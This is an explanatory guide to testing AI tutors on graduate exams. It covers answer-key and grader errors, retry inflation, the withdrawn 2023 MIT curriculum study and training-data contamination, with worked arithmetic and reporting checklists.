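# Testing AI tutors on graduate exams: checking answers, detecting leaked questions and trusting automated grades

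## What it means to test an AI tutor with a graduate exam

An AI tutor is a language model (a program that replies to text with text) set up to help someone learn. It explains ideas, gives hints, checks a student's work and writes practice problems. Some tutors are products with a lot of software around the model, while others are general chatbots with a page of instructions. *StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE (an admission test for graduate schools), built each of its AI tutors from two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for the live conversation. It defined a tutor by its model and reasoning setting, so a new model counts as a new tutor.

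In the large university mathematics class studied in *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), students asked for an explanation in 49% of their questions, a check of something they had already done in 24%, and a hint in 9%. A model has to get the mathematics right to help with any of these. If it cannot solve a problem, it is a poor judge of whether a student has solved it. In that class, annotators found only 75.3% of the model's answers fully correct.

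Exams are a convenient way to test an AI tutor because the questions already exist, the examiner knows the answers, and past students' marks give the result a familiar scale. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) used a doctoral qualifying exam for roughly this reason, since universities already use such exams to decide who may continue towards a PhD. Exams measure problem solving, which is only part of tutoring.

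### Three kinds of question

Graduate exams mix three kinds of question, and one topic can supply all of them. Take a help desk with a single clerk. Customers arrive at random, 2 an hour on average, and the clerk spends a random time on each, 20 minutes on average. (Both the gaps between arrivals and the service times follow the exponential distribution, the standard textbook case.)

A closed question has a single final answer: a number, a formula or an option. For example, the answer to "How long does a customer wait, on average, before service begins?" might be 40 minutes. To mark it, a grader (whoever or whatever assigns the mark) needs only the answer key, the list of final answers that the examiner considers correct. This takes little work, and a program can do most of it, but the grader learns nothing about the argument. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues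 (2026) therefore object to using final-answer accuracy as a measure of reasoning, since a model can also reach a correct answer by recalling it or by a shortcut.

A derivation is a chain of calculations from given assumptions to a result. For example, an exam might ask students to derive the average wait in a queue with arrival rate λ and service rate μ. To answer well, a student works out the probability of each queue length, uses these to find the average number of customers present, λ/(μ − λ), and multiplies that by the average service time, 1/μ. The result is λ/(μ(μ − λ)), which for λ = 2 and μ = 3 per hour is two thirds of an hour, the same 40 minutes. Grading only the last line would give full marks to a student who remembers the formula and writes nonsense above it, and no marks to one who drops a factor early but does the rest correctly. So examiners write a marking scheme, which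 sets how many points each step or error is worth.

The form of the marking scheme matters a lot for mid-level answers. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) cites an experiment by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng in which four instructors marked 20 physics answers. Their agreement on mid-level answers was 0.28 when they gave one overall judgement per answer and 0.89 when they used a checklist, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is tiny, especially for mid-level answers, but the gap is very wide.

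A proof question states the conclusion, for example "prove that the queue settles into a steady state if and only if λ < μ." Sound and unsound attempts all end with the same statement, so a grader can't mark them by comparing final answers. The examiner can supply a full worked proof as a reference, but there may be many other valid proofs. The grader has to check each step of the proof as written and decide how much the writer may leave out. One of the marking schemes in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of language models as graders, lets the writer omit a step if a specialist would find it trivial. People mark graduate work this way, and it is hard to automate.

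Researchers are trying two ways to avoid the cost of expert marking. The first is a model grader, a language model trained on experts' annotations to mark answers. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses one, and its problems include 45 proofs from doctoral qualifying exams, graduate textbooks and a student contest. The second is to require proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step.

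### From the exam paper to the headline figure

A figure such as "80% correct" comes out of a chain with six links: the questions, the answer key, the test conditions (instructions, tools, limits), the model's answers, the grader and the score. Put the help-desk question into an invented exam of 20 questions, one mark each, and suppose the model gets 15 of the other 19 right. A correct answer of 40 minutes then makes 80%, and a wrong one leaves 75%. A single fault at any link is enough to give the wrong figure:

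| Link | What goes wrong | Fair figure | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The wording omits "before service begins". The model counts the service time too and answers 60 minutes. It would have solved the clear version. | 80% | 75% |
| Answer key | The examiner typed 60 by mistake. The model answers 40. | 80% | 75% |
| Test conditions | Web search was on. The model cannot solve the problem but copies 40 from a posted solution. | 75% | 80% |
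| Model's answers | The model gets this question right three times in four. The only recorded attempt is the fourth. | 78.75% | 75% |
| Grader | The model writes "2/3 hour". A program looks for "40" and fails it. | 80% | 75% |
| Score | The model gives no answer, and the evaluator drops the question instead of counting it wrong. | 75% | 78.9% |

Each row has only one faulty question, but published test sets can have far more. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six sets of closed physics problems and trace apparent model errors to their source. Of 308 apparent errors, the physicists attributed 194 to a defective question or answer key, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model under test.

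Those counts don't translate directly into a corrected score. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. But the auditors had also removed 86 of the 202 questions, and they had looked only at questions where the model had failed every attempt in an earlier trial. Removing those questions could by itself raise the score to about 82%, since 47.3% of 202 is about 95.5 correct answers, and 95.5 out of the remaining 116 is 82%. The removals were justified, since nobody can fairly mark an answer to a broken question, but they mean that the two percentages come from different sets of questions.

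In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) documented each step of their test. They gave four models the 2024 and 2025 national papers in electrical and computer engineering. They started with 440 multiple-choice questions, dropped 7 as ambiguous before any model saw them, and graded the answers against the official key. They asked each model every question once in Persian and once in English, through a commercial web interface whose search feature they did not switch off. One author read all 3,464 replies, and the 8 that named no clear option counted as wrong. GPT-5, tested in October 2025, scored 79.9%.

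Some of these choices, such as dropping 7 questions, hardly matter. If GPT-5 had failed all 7 in both languages, its score would have been 78.6%. The open web access is more worrying, because the results don't show how often a model looked something up. The single attempt also hides a good deal of inconsistency. GPT-5 answered 62 of the 433 questions correctly in one language and wrongly in the other. These were split almost evenly between the two languages, so the total scores differed by only 1.4 points.

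### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader can go wrong in two directions. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers (or valid proofs) that the grader fails. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers (or flawed proofs) that it passes. Some papers call these harshness and leniency, or report their complements, the true positive rate and the true negative rate. With invented numbers for 100 answers:

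| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct answers | 76 | 4 false rejections |
| 20 wrong answers | 6 false acceptances | 14 |

The false rejection rate is 4 out of 80 correct answers, or 5%, and the false acceptance rate is 6 out of 20 wrong answers, or 30%. The two denominators are easy to mix up. The reported score is 76 + 6 = 82%, close to the true 80%, because the errors mostly cancel. They won't cancel for a weaker model with 40 correct answers and 60 wrong ones. The same grader would pass 38 + 18 = 56 of that model's answers, putting its score 16 points above the true 40%.

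Ansari and colleagues report a clear case of false rejection. A problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P with a fourth on top. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's √6P/18. The benchmark's grading program, which scores an answer by how different it looks from the key, gave it zero.

False acceptances are harder to notice because nobody has a reason to recheck an answer that passed. For four of their six problem sets, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had failed every attempt, so that part of the audit could not have caught a wrong answer that the grader had marked correct.

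### GPT-4 and a quantum computing final, April 2023

Human graders let wrong answers through too. One instance is on record because the examiner published the whole script. In *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, describes giving the company's GPT-4 the 2019 final from his course at the University of Texas at Austin. It was an honors course for advanced undergraduates, so a little below graduate level. Aaronson believed the exam had never been on the public internet. He pasted in the questions as LaTeX source code, started a fresh chat for each of the seven problems and allowed one attempt. His teaching assistant, Justin Yirka, marked the answers as he would a student's.

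GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100, which Aaronson considered a B. The students averaged 74.4, though many of the weaker ones had dropped the course before the final. GPT-4 did best on true/false and conceptual questions and worst on calculations, where it often chose the right method but made mistakes carrying it out.

The first published score was 73. One question asked for a density matrix, a table of numbers that describes the state of a quantum bit and whose diagonal entries must add up to 1. The diagonal entries in GPT-4's answer added up to 4/3. Yirka gave it 5 points out of 5, and Aaronson cut the mark to 1 after readers of the blog objected. This false acceptance by a well-qualified grader had added four points to the total, and it was caught only because the answer was public.

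Other marks show how much the score depends on the grading rules. In the true/false section, Aaronson and Yirka graded only the verdict, as they did for students, so GPT-4 got full credit for a correct "true" about the Bell inequality even though it justified the answer with an unrelated theorem. On another question, GPT-4 gave the period of 2^r modulo 105 as 24 instead of 12. Yirka gave it 1 point out of 2 for the working, then 3 out of 3 on a later part whose answer was wrong only because it used the 24. A grader who only compared final answers with a key would have given zero for both parts.

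The quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney disputed the answer key for one true/false question, and Aaronson agreed that the wording was unclear. On a circuit-drawing question, GPT-4 earned 1 point out of 5, but when Aaronson varied the instructions, one version produced an almost entirely correct explanation. He rightly kept the first mark, because picking the best of several attempts would have made it a different test.

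This is a dated measure of AI, based on one attempt at one exam by a model that has long since been overtaken. It is still an unusually good record of an exam, because anyone can read each question, answer and mark, and disagree with the marking.

### Where models stand in late 2026

An MIT committee reported on August 13, 2026 that AI can already produce credible solutions to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", including essays, proofs, code, and mathematics and science problems (MIT, 2026). This is the judgement of a group of faculty, students and staff after five months of meetings and research, not a measured score, and it does not extend to graduate courses. The committee urged instructors to move towards oral exams, portfolios and conversations in class. In *AI and education*, the letter that released the report on August 25, MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth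 (2026), called the moment a watershed for all of higher education.

A model's score on graduate-level problems can rise when flawed questions and reference answers are repaired. The best evidence from Ansari and colleagues is a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, because the physicists repaired 29 questions or reference answers, dropped only one problem, and kept the same grader throughout. GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 61.0% to 87.2% (September 2026). On CritPt, a set of research-style physics problems, the model's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. The auditors could cover only 56 of them and wrote their own answers because the official ones are secret. The model scored 82.6% against those answers before the auditors changed any questions. After repairs, it scored 87.5% on the 54 problems they kept.

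In mathematics, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts the history of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with closed answers. Models solved about 2% at its launch in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90% by the summer of 2026. The later figure seems to be for the hardest tier, which was added after the launch, so the real improvement is probably larger than a rise from 2% to 90%. Models have progressed as far in formal proof, with four tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) on October 29, 2026. According to Epoch AI, that benchmark uses 100 private problems at graduate or advanced-undergraduate level and checks the proofs with Lean.

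When scores are this high, small grading faults can badly distort the error count. If a model gets 95 questions out of 100 right, a grader that fails 5% of correct answers nearly doubles its apparent errors, from 5 to almost 10. The real errors can also be odd. In one problem that the physicists kept, GPT-5.6-Sol had to add up three symmetry factors, numbers that count equivalent ways of drawing a diagram. On each of four attempts, it found all three correctly (48, 16 and 128) but gave the sum of their reciprocals instead of the sum of the factors.

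## Preparing the questions, the answer key and the test conditions

Examiners settle the questions, the answer key and the test conditions before the model answers. They can't yet know whose score a choice will help, so these choices are easier to trust than corrections made after the results are in.

### Questions that stand on their own

One exam paper may cover only half of a course. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about the whole course can list the syllabus topics, allocate marks to each according to its share of the teaching, and fill the gaps with questions from earlier years' papers. The mix of closed questions, derivations and proofs should also match the real exam, since a score on closed questions is weak evidence of how well an AI tutor can write proofs.

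Each question then has to make sense to a reader who has only the text. Many exam questions don't, because they rely on a figure, a table at the back of the paper, a convention from the lectures or an earlier part. Suppose part (a) of the help-desk question asks for the average wait before service begins, and part (b) reads "Use your answer to find how many customers are waiting on average." With 2 arrivals an hour and a wait of two thirds of an hour, the answer to (b) is 4/3. But if an evaluator sends (b) alone, nobody can answer it, because its text includes neither number.

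One fix is to send both parts together, as a student would see them, but then a mistake in (a) can lead to a wrong answer in (b), so the grader needs a rule for errors carried forward. The other is to write "the average wait is 40 minutes" into (b) and send the parts separately, which makes (b) independent of (a) but also a little easier. Either is fine if the evaluator reports which one they used.

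A quick check is to give a colleague the exact text file that the model will receive and ask what is missing. Converting a PDF to plain text often drops a subscript or a minus sign from a formula, and the examiner is the person least likely to notice because they know what the question is supposed to say. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad dropped their 7 ambiguous questions at this stage, before any model had seen them. When questions are removed after a model has answered them, it is hard to tell whether the evaluator removed them because they were flawed or because the model failed them.

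### What a faulty answer key does to a score

If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every question will score about 95%. In general, a model that gets a share *a* of the questions right will score about *a*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of wrong answers in the key. This assumes that the key's errors fall evenly on easy and hard questions and that the model never makes the same mistake as the examiner. A true score of 80% falls only to 76%, but the distortion is greater near the top of the scale. A model that is right 98% of the time will score 93.1%, so it appears to make 6.9 errors per hundred questions, but 4.9 of those come from errors in the key.

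A score above the ceiling is also a concern. A model that scores 98% against a key with 5% of its answers wrong must have reproduced some of the wrong answers. It may have made the same easy mistakes as the examiner, or the key may have been in its training data.

A second expert who solves the exam without seeing the answer key can catch errors in it. If each expert gets 5% of the answers wrong, independently of the other, they will disagree on just under 10% of the questions and both be wrong on only 0.25%. On a 40-question exam, that leaves about four disagreements to settle. The check is weaker if the experts' errors aren't independent. Someone who reads the key first and goes along with it will miss many of its errors, and two experts who misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way will agree on a wrong answer. For derivations and proofs, the second expert may also take a route that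 the marking scheme should allow but doesn't.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a well-studied case of what happens with lighter checking. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions with short, checkable answers. The organisers first put each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine the questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set, of which 2,500 are public.

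*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers worked under a five-minute limit, which is little time to check an advanced solution in someone else's speciality.

The filter probably increased the share of questions with wrong keys. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question is kept as too hard for AI. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Any examiner who keeps only the questions that a model appears to get wrong will increase the share of wrong keys in the same way.

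The organisers audited Humanity's Last Exam in two main rounds, each on a sample of 200 questions, and found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with the published literature. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues replied with a figure of 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to count against a question.

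So the two sides are closer than they look, since part of the gap depends on how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. Expert disagreement also doesn't prove that the key is wrong. In research-level biology, two competent people can read the same papers and disagree, and a question that divides them is a poor exam question even if the key turns out to be right. If all of the disputed 18% of answers were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 82% on those subjects. That limit hardly mattered when OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on HLE, but it matters a lot for the models of late 2026.

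*HLE-Verified* (2026) describes the most extensive repair. Experts, with cross-checks from models, first reviewed each question and its final answer, and passed 668 as correct. Two experts then independently repaired each question that looked flawed but fixable, models helped check for inconsistencies, and another expert made the final decision. This produced another 1,143 questions, leaving 689 of the 2,500 in neither group. On questions whose original wording or answer was wrong, the tested models' average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the repairs.

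A rise of that size suggests that the models had often been right, or would have been if the question had made sense. But models also helped with the checking, so some of the new answers may have shifted towards the answers models tend to give. The independent expert repairs are meant to prevent this.

HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. An HLE score can now come from the original set, the verified set or HLE-Diamond, and scores from different sets are not comparable.

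Answer keys can be wrong even when expert mathematicians write and vet the problems, as they did for Epoch AI's FrontierMath. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on June 12, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. An ordinary course exam should have fewer errors because its questions are easier and students have already found many of the mistakes, but a new exam written to be hard for AI has neither advantage.

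### Settling the conditions before the first run

A model's score depends on the settings used in the test. When OpenAI announced o3-mini in early 2025, it reported two scores on FrontierMath, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's own run, at high reasoning effort, gave 11%. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of the Epoch team wrote that they did not know how the higher score was produced. It could have come from extra computing power, tools, additional software around the model or a majority vote over many answers. The commenter was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model, which would make 11% the relevant score for someone choosing a tutor.

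The evaluator should first record the exact model version and the date, because a provider can change the model behind a product name. The record should then give the full prompt, including any instructions about the form of the answer. It is best to develop the prompt on a different paper, such as last year's, and not to use the test paper until every setting is final. If an evaluator tries five prompts on the test paper and reports only the best result, chance tends to inflate the reported score.

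Reasoning effort and length limits matter because current models write out long chains of intermediate work before they answer. The Nature paper on HLE sorted the answers of several 2025 models by length in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Accuracy rose with length up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell, which the paper interprets as a sign that a larger token budget is not always better. But hard questions tend to draw long answers, so the fall may be due to the questions rather than the budget. Only testing the same questions under different limits could settle this. A limit of a few thousand tokens would still cut some answers off before they reached a result.

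Tools change what the exam measures. A model with a code interpreter can estimate the help-desk wait by simulating a million customers, which is fine if the course allows it, but not if the question is meant to test the derivation. Web access is riskier because the model may find the solutions online. The simplest policy is to allow the model the same tools as students, and to report a second score with any extra tools the tutor will have in practice.

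Limits can also be set in money and time. For its test on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, $300 and 72 hours. A course exam needs far less, but this kind of limit is useful because anyone with the same budget can repeat the test.

The test also needs a rule for combining the results of multiple attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on easy questions grouped into families of four closely related prompts. In November 2026, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly. They scored 100% if one correct answer per family was enough, but averaged 85.8% if all four had to be correct. The stricter rule is arguably closer to what a student cares about in a tutor.

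Finally, the evaluator has to decide what counts as no answer. Under HLE's grading instructions, the model grader records "None" when a reply contains no definite final answer. A refusal, an empty reply or an answer cut off by the token limit should count as wrong, as it would for a student. But if a server crashes, the evaluator can send the question again, provided they set this rule beforehand and log each case.

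Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* reports these details in little space. Its main table has one row per test, with the number of questions, the number of repeats, the form of the answer, the scoring rule, and whether the model has tools. For HLE-Diamond, the row lists 1,000 questions (half on reasoning, half on knowledge), one run, no tools, and a language model that checks whether each answer matches the key.

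### The MIT curriculum study of 2023

In June 2023, the preprint *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) went viral under headlines such as "GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT EECS Curriculum" (EECS is electrical engineering and computer science). Several of its 15 authors were MIT professors. They had collected 1,679 questions, split into 4,550 parts, from problem sets, midterms and finals in 30 undergraduate courses. The perfect score was on a random sample of 288, drawn from those with solutions and no images.

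GPT-4 took repeated attempts to reach 100%. It answered each question, then graded its own answer from 0 to 5 using the question and the reference solution. If an answer scored below 5, GPT-4 tried the question again with the next method, until every answer had scored 5.

| Method added | Reported score | Left unsolved, of 288 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the question alone | 90% | about 29 |
| Three similar questions with solutions in the prompt | 93% | about 20 |
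| An instruction to reason step by step | 95% | about 14 |
| A critique of its own answer, then a new answer | 97% | about 9 |
| Answers in the role of various experts | 100% | 0 |

Three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, came across the preprint on June 16 and within two hours had doubts about its dataset. Their published critique said that a significant part of the test set let the model cheat, like a student "fed the answers to a test right before taking it." On June 24, three of the paper's authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, released a public statement about it, and the paper was soon withdrawn. iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises a report in the Chronicle of Higher Education, adds that some of the authors had not expected the preprint to appear. Solar-Lezama told the Chronicle that MIT instructors had not given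 permission to use their course materials, although a co-author had assured him they had.

People usually tell this as a story about one mistake, but the study had several, and they did not all matter equally.

Some of the 288 questions were unanswerable as written. Splitting 1,679 questions into parts can easily cause this fault. Zhang and colleagues put the question's general set-up before each part, but a part may also need the result of the previous one. A careful grader could not have awarded 100% if the sample contained even one such question, so the perfect score was a warning sign. Another was in the paper's appendix, where GPT-4 supposedly solved 89% of the parts whose reference solution was an image, such as a drawing, but only 81% of the multiple-choice parts. This is strange because a model that replied in text should have found the multiple-choice parts easier.

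The worked examples leaked answers through the prompt rather than through the training data. Showing a model some solved problems first is fine, but the study chose the three questions most similar to the test question. Parts of the same question share most of their text, so an example could easily be another part of the same question, with a solution that gave the answer away.

The retries used the reference solution to decide when to stop, so the model got up to four more attempts at only the questions it still had wrong. Its score is therefore not comparable to that of a student who takes the exam once.

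The examples and the retries can explain only the rise from 90% to 100%, because the first answers had neither. The 90% was a bigger problem, because marking by hand gave a much lower score. Chowdhuri and colleagues ran the first step again and marked the answers themselves, with some help from volunteers with PhD-level expertise. Of the answers to the first 96 questions, about 58% were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Giving full credit for all the rest would raise the score only to 68%. They warned that the marking was unfinished and not yet double-checked, but a few disputed marks can't explain a gap of more than 20 points between 68% and 90%. Most likely, GPT-4 graded its own answers too leniently.

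### How retries raise a score

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a question on each independent try, and can keep trying until the grader marks an answer correct, its chance of succeeding within *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 50%, that chance rises from 50% with one try to 75% with two, 87.5% with three and 93.75% with four, even though the model is no more likely to solve the question on the fourth try than on the first.

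How much retries inflate an exam score depends on how the model's failures are spread across the questions. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest will stay at 50% however often it tries, while one with an even chance on every question will rise from 50% to about 94% with four tries. Both have the same single-try score, so graders can't correct a retried score without a record of the first attempts.

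If a model can retry questions that have only a few possible answers, it can get them all right by guessing. As long as it never repeats an answer, it needs at most two tries for a true/false question and four for a four-option question.

Retries also give the grader more chances to pass a wrong answer. If the grader passes 10% of wrong answers, an unanswerable question has a 10% chance of being marked correct on one try, 34% within four tries and 65% within ten. If the model retries until an answer passes, an unanswerable question will eventually be marked correct, which may be how the MIT study reached 100% with such questions in the sample.

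Multiple attempts are still allowed. An evaluator can run the whole exam four times and report the average. If a tutor writes four answers and gives the student the most common one, that can count as a single attempt, because the tutor doesn't need the answer key to do this. Evaluators can also report how often at least one answer in four is right, as long as nobody presents that as the exam score.

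### What a report should state

To let somebody else repeat the test, a report needs to state:

- where the questions come from, how the evaluator chose them, and which ones the evaluator left out and why, with separate counts for whole questions and parts
- the exact text of each question as the model received it, or a sample if the exam must stay private
- who wrote the answer key, who solved the exam independently, how often they disagreed and how they settled it
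- the model's full version name, the dates of the runs, and whether the evaluator used a chat product or a developer interface
- the complete prompt, including any worked examples and how the evaluator picked them
- the reasoning effort, and the limits on tokens, time and money
- the tools available, and whether the model could reach the web
- the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, and whether anything with access to the key influenced a retry
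- what counted as no answer, how many there were, and which questions the evaluator sent again after a technical failure
- who or what graded the answers, and with what instructions
- every change to the questions or the key after the first run, with the score before and after
- the model's full answers and the mark for each, so that readers can find the mistakes that the evaluator missed

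## Checking whether the exam was in the training data

Language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes the exam questions, their solutions or close variants of either, the exam is contaminated, and the model may answer correctly from memory. Students will ask a tutor questions that nobody has posted online, so a score that depends on memory overstates how much the tutor will help them.

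Examiners can rarely establish whether an exam was in a model's training data, because most developers don't publish that data and every test for contamination misses some cases. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable. They argue that human-level AI is impossible, so they have a reason to favor this finding, but evidence from developers also supports it.

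### How exam questions get into training data

Exam questions get into training data most directly through web pages. Lecturers post past papers with solutions, students upload them to file-sharing sites, and people ask about single questions on forums. Textbook exercises are especially likely to appear online, because many people write up solutions to the same book and examiners borrow from it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests, found questions from real exams online more often than questions from other sources.

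Deleting exact copies of exam questions from the training data doesn't remove every trace of them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and synthetic problems derived from the originals as traces that can survive. Questions can also leak in through translation. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus in 36 languages, with about 35,000 documents per language flagged for overlap with common tests. These documents were filtered out for a controlled experiment, but not from the released corpus.

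Exam questions also enter the training data after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to practice problems. These problem sets look a lot like exams, and other models wrote or reworded many of the problems in them.

The chip company NVIDIA searched its post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026). These samples made up only 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those checked. The matches covered a quarter of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while eight other benchmarks had none.

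Many of the matches were altered versions of the exam questions. Some MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese with a new last line asking, for example, for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam appeared as paraphrases and inside larger problems whose solutions include the exam's answer as an intermediate step. The help-desk question from the first section could also leak this way, through an exercise that uses the same rates but asks how long a customer spends at a bank counter in total. The answer is 60 minutes, but the solution first works out the 40-minute wait that the help-desk question asks for.

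NVIDIA removed these samples before training, so they show what circulates in such data, not what its models memorised. Other developers may use the same public collections without checking them as carefully.

NVIDIA also counted a sample as contaminated if it used the same method as a benchmark question, even if the numbers differed. That is too strict for a course exam, since lecturers set exercises so that students practise the methods on the exam. A more sensible rule would allow the model to have seen the method but not the question or its answer.

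Marking schemes can leak too. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a task from a benchmark for AI agents that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The benchmark's hidden tests check the range of each voice, but the task doesn't mention ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the ranges for all four voices. Every harmony textbook gives vocal ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence of a leak. But according to an automatic judge, the model listed apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor.

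### Experiments with a known number of copies

Researchers can measure how leaked questions affect a model's score by adding them to its training data on purpose. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (January 2026) with MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on otherwise clean text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test.

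Up to 10 copies had almost no effect on the score. At around 100 copies, it jumped to the ceiling.

The researchers then made two versions of each problem, one with new wording and the same numbers, and one with the same wording and new numbers. Scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the same as for models that had not been trained on the test. This showed that the models had memorized the text without learning any mathematics from it.

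The experiment doesn't show that rewording an exam will expose every contaminated model. The models it tested were too small to solve competition problems, so the clean ones also scored about 0%. A frontier model that had memorised an exam would fall back to its real ability, which might be 80% or 90%, and that drop would be much harder to see.

The figure of 100 copies doesn't apply to frontier models either. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model was trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of its training data. No course exam makes up nearly that much of a frontier model's training data. But the larger models in the experiment gained more from each copy, so a much larger one might need far fewer. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

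Two other results are more likely to hold in general, although the exact numbers may not. Models reproduced long memorised solutions less reliably, because one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest. They also did worse when they chose their words more randomly. Raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut the score of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40. If larger models behave similarly, leaks are a bigger threat to short final answers than to two-page proofs.

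### What later training does to a leak

Those models had only been through pretraining. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) studied the effects of leaked test questions through the later stages of training. They continued pretraining four open models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the early part of this data included five copies each of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The other version's data included neither test.

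The contaminated models' scores rose at first, then fell as the models were trained on more clean text, until there was no consistent gap between the two versions. The gap came back after the researchers gave both versions the same clean post-training. It was above 2 percentage points in all but one case and reached 4 points for the smallest model. The error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for random variation between training runs, which could matter for gaps this small.

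Fine-tuning on worked examples improved the contaminated models' scores only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning also gave them an advantage on related tests that had not leaked, which Kocyigit and Yildirim take as a sign that the models learned something general from the leaked problems. This is open to doubt for mathematics, because the related test, GSMPlus, consists of edited GSM8K problems, and a model that has memorized the originals may score higher on the edited versions too.

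Examiners should test the finished model that students will use, because finding no sign of leaked questions in the pretrained version doesn't rule out leaks during post-training.

A steadily rising score is not a sign of clean data either. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how the developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, tracked its scores during training and saw nothing odd. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose smoothly from 32.3% to 43.4%, while its score on a coding test rose by even more. The developers learned that GPQA Diamond was in the training data only when outsiders inspected the data.

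### How much a leak inflates a score

Suppose 30% of an exam's questions have leaked, the model always gets those right, and its overall score is 85%. The leaked questions account for 30 of the 85 points. The other 55 points come from the remaining 70% of the exam, so the model got 55/70, or about 79%, of the unseen questions right.

If a share *L* of the questions has leaked and the model's overall score is *s*, its score on the rest is at least (*s* − *L*)/(1 − *L*). The score is exactly this if the model got every leaked question right. If it got some wrong, more of its points must have come from the other questions.

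The same leak does much more for a weak model than for a strong one:

| Score on unseen questions | Score with 30% leaked | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| 79% | 85% | 6 points |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points |

Remembering leaked questions can only slightly raise the score of a model that would get nearly everything right anyway. But in the last row, the leak still hides three in every ten errors, which matters to anyone counting mistakes.

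This arithmetic may also explain a finding in *BenchChecker* (2026), which removed contaminated tasks from a benchmark of software bugs. The ten leading systems lost less than 10% of their scores on bugs that take up to an hour to fix, but more than 20% on bugs that take one to four hours. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder. That may be true, but leaks would have a larger effect on the harder tasks even if the models had memorised the same share of each.

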